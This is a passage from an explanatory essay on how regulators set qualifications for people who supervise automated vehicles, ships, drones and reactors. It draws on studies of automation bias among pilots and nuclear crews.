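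Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles creates the role of technical supervisor, who can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or switch the vehicle off. The vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself and must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people. Although the supervisor never steers, the law requires them to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as a driving licence. A degree may help a supervisor understand a fault message, but it less obviously helps them judge a traffic scene on a screen.

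The International Maritime Organization has worked on the principle that every autonomous ship has a human master, who may be ashore but must be able to intervene. It planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026, with a binding one to take effect in 2032. Today's masters have spent years at sea, but if future ones start their careers in a control room, shipping will face the problem Bainbridge described, a generation of operators who never did the work by hand.

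By contrast, two US proposals would lower the qualification because the machine should be safe without help. The FAA's August 2025 proposal for drones flying beyond their operator's sight would not require the people overseeing the flights to have a pilot's certificate. The drones would fly automatically and have no manual controls. The company would train its staff and name a supervisor responsible for the whole operation.

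In 2024, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed not to examine and license each operator individually at new reactors whose design can keep radiation within limits after an accident without any human action. The plant's owner would instead train and qualify operators under a general licence. The operators would still monitor the reactor and be able to shut it down.

This is reasonable for rescue, since there is little point in testing whether people can act within four seconds if nobody has to. But an operator who is not needed for safety may still be able to do harm. The Waymo in Austin had stopped correctly and needed no rescue, but it drove on after a person gave it a wrong answer. A regulator that lowers the qualification should therefore also limit what the operator can make the machine do, as the drone proposal does by removing manual control.

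The regulator must also check that the claims about the machine and the person do not depend on each other. On the 737 MAX, confidence in the pilots justified weaker demands on the machine, and the new rules allow the reverse. If a company used both arguments for the same failure, neither the person nor the machine would be prepared to deal with it.

### From students and drivers to experts

Much of the evidence on operators comes from ordinary drivers and from students in simulations. Professional operators differ from both groups in their training, in what they risk by making a mistake, and in how companies select them. The clearest sign that these differences matter is Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear experiment, in which licensed crews handled a failure no worse when they had more automation.

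Experts, however, also rely too much on automation. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (1998) gave professional pilots in a simulator a false engine-fire message while the engine's other readings were normal. All of them shut the engine down, even though many had said beforehand that such a message alone would not be enough reason to do so. In the study by Casner and colleagues, 12 of the 16 pilots followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, although they had far more experience than any student.

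Expertise seems to help mainly in situations people have practised. The pilots in the 2013 experiment handled familiar emergencies well but struggled when the same emergencies surprised them. Research on students may therefore be a fair guide to how experts will handle failures that are new to both groups, but not failures that the experts rehearse every six months. This is an inference from separate studies, not a direct comparison.

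General tendencies carry over from one field to another better than specific measurements do. For example, a driver's takeover time in a simulator is a poor guide to how long a ship's officer needs, because the officer has to walk to the controls. Remote assistance is a new profession, and there is not much research on how accurately assistants answer or how their accuracy changes over a shift. Employers could measure both by occasionally mixing recorded cases with known answers, such as a school bus with its stop arms out, into the live requests.
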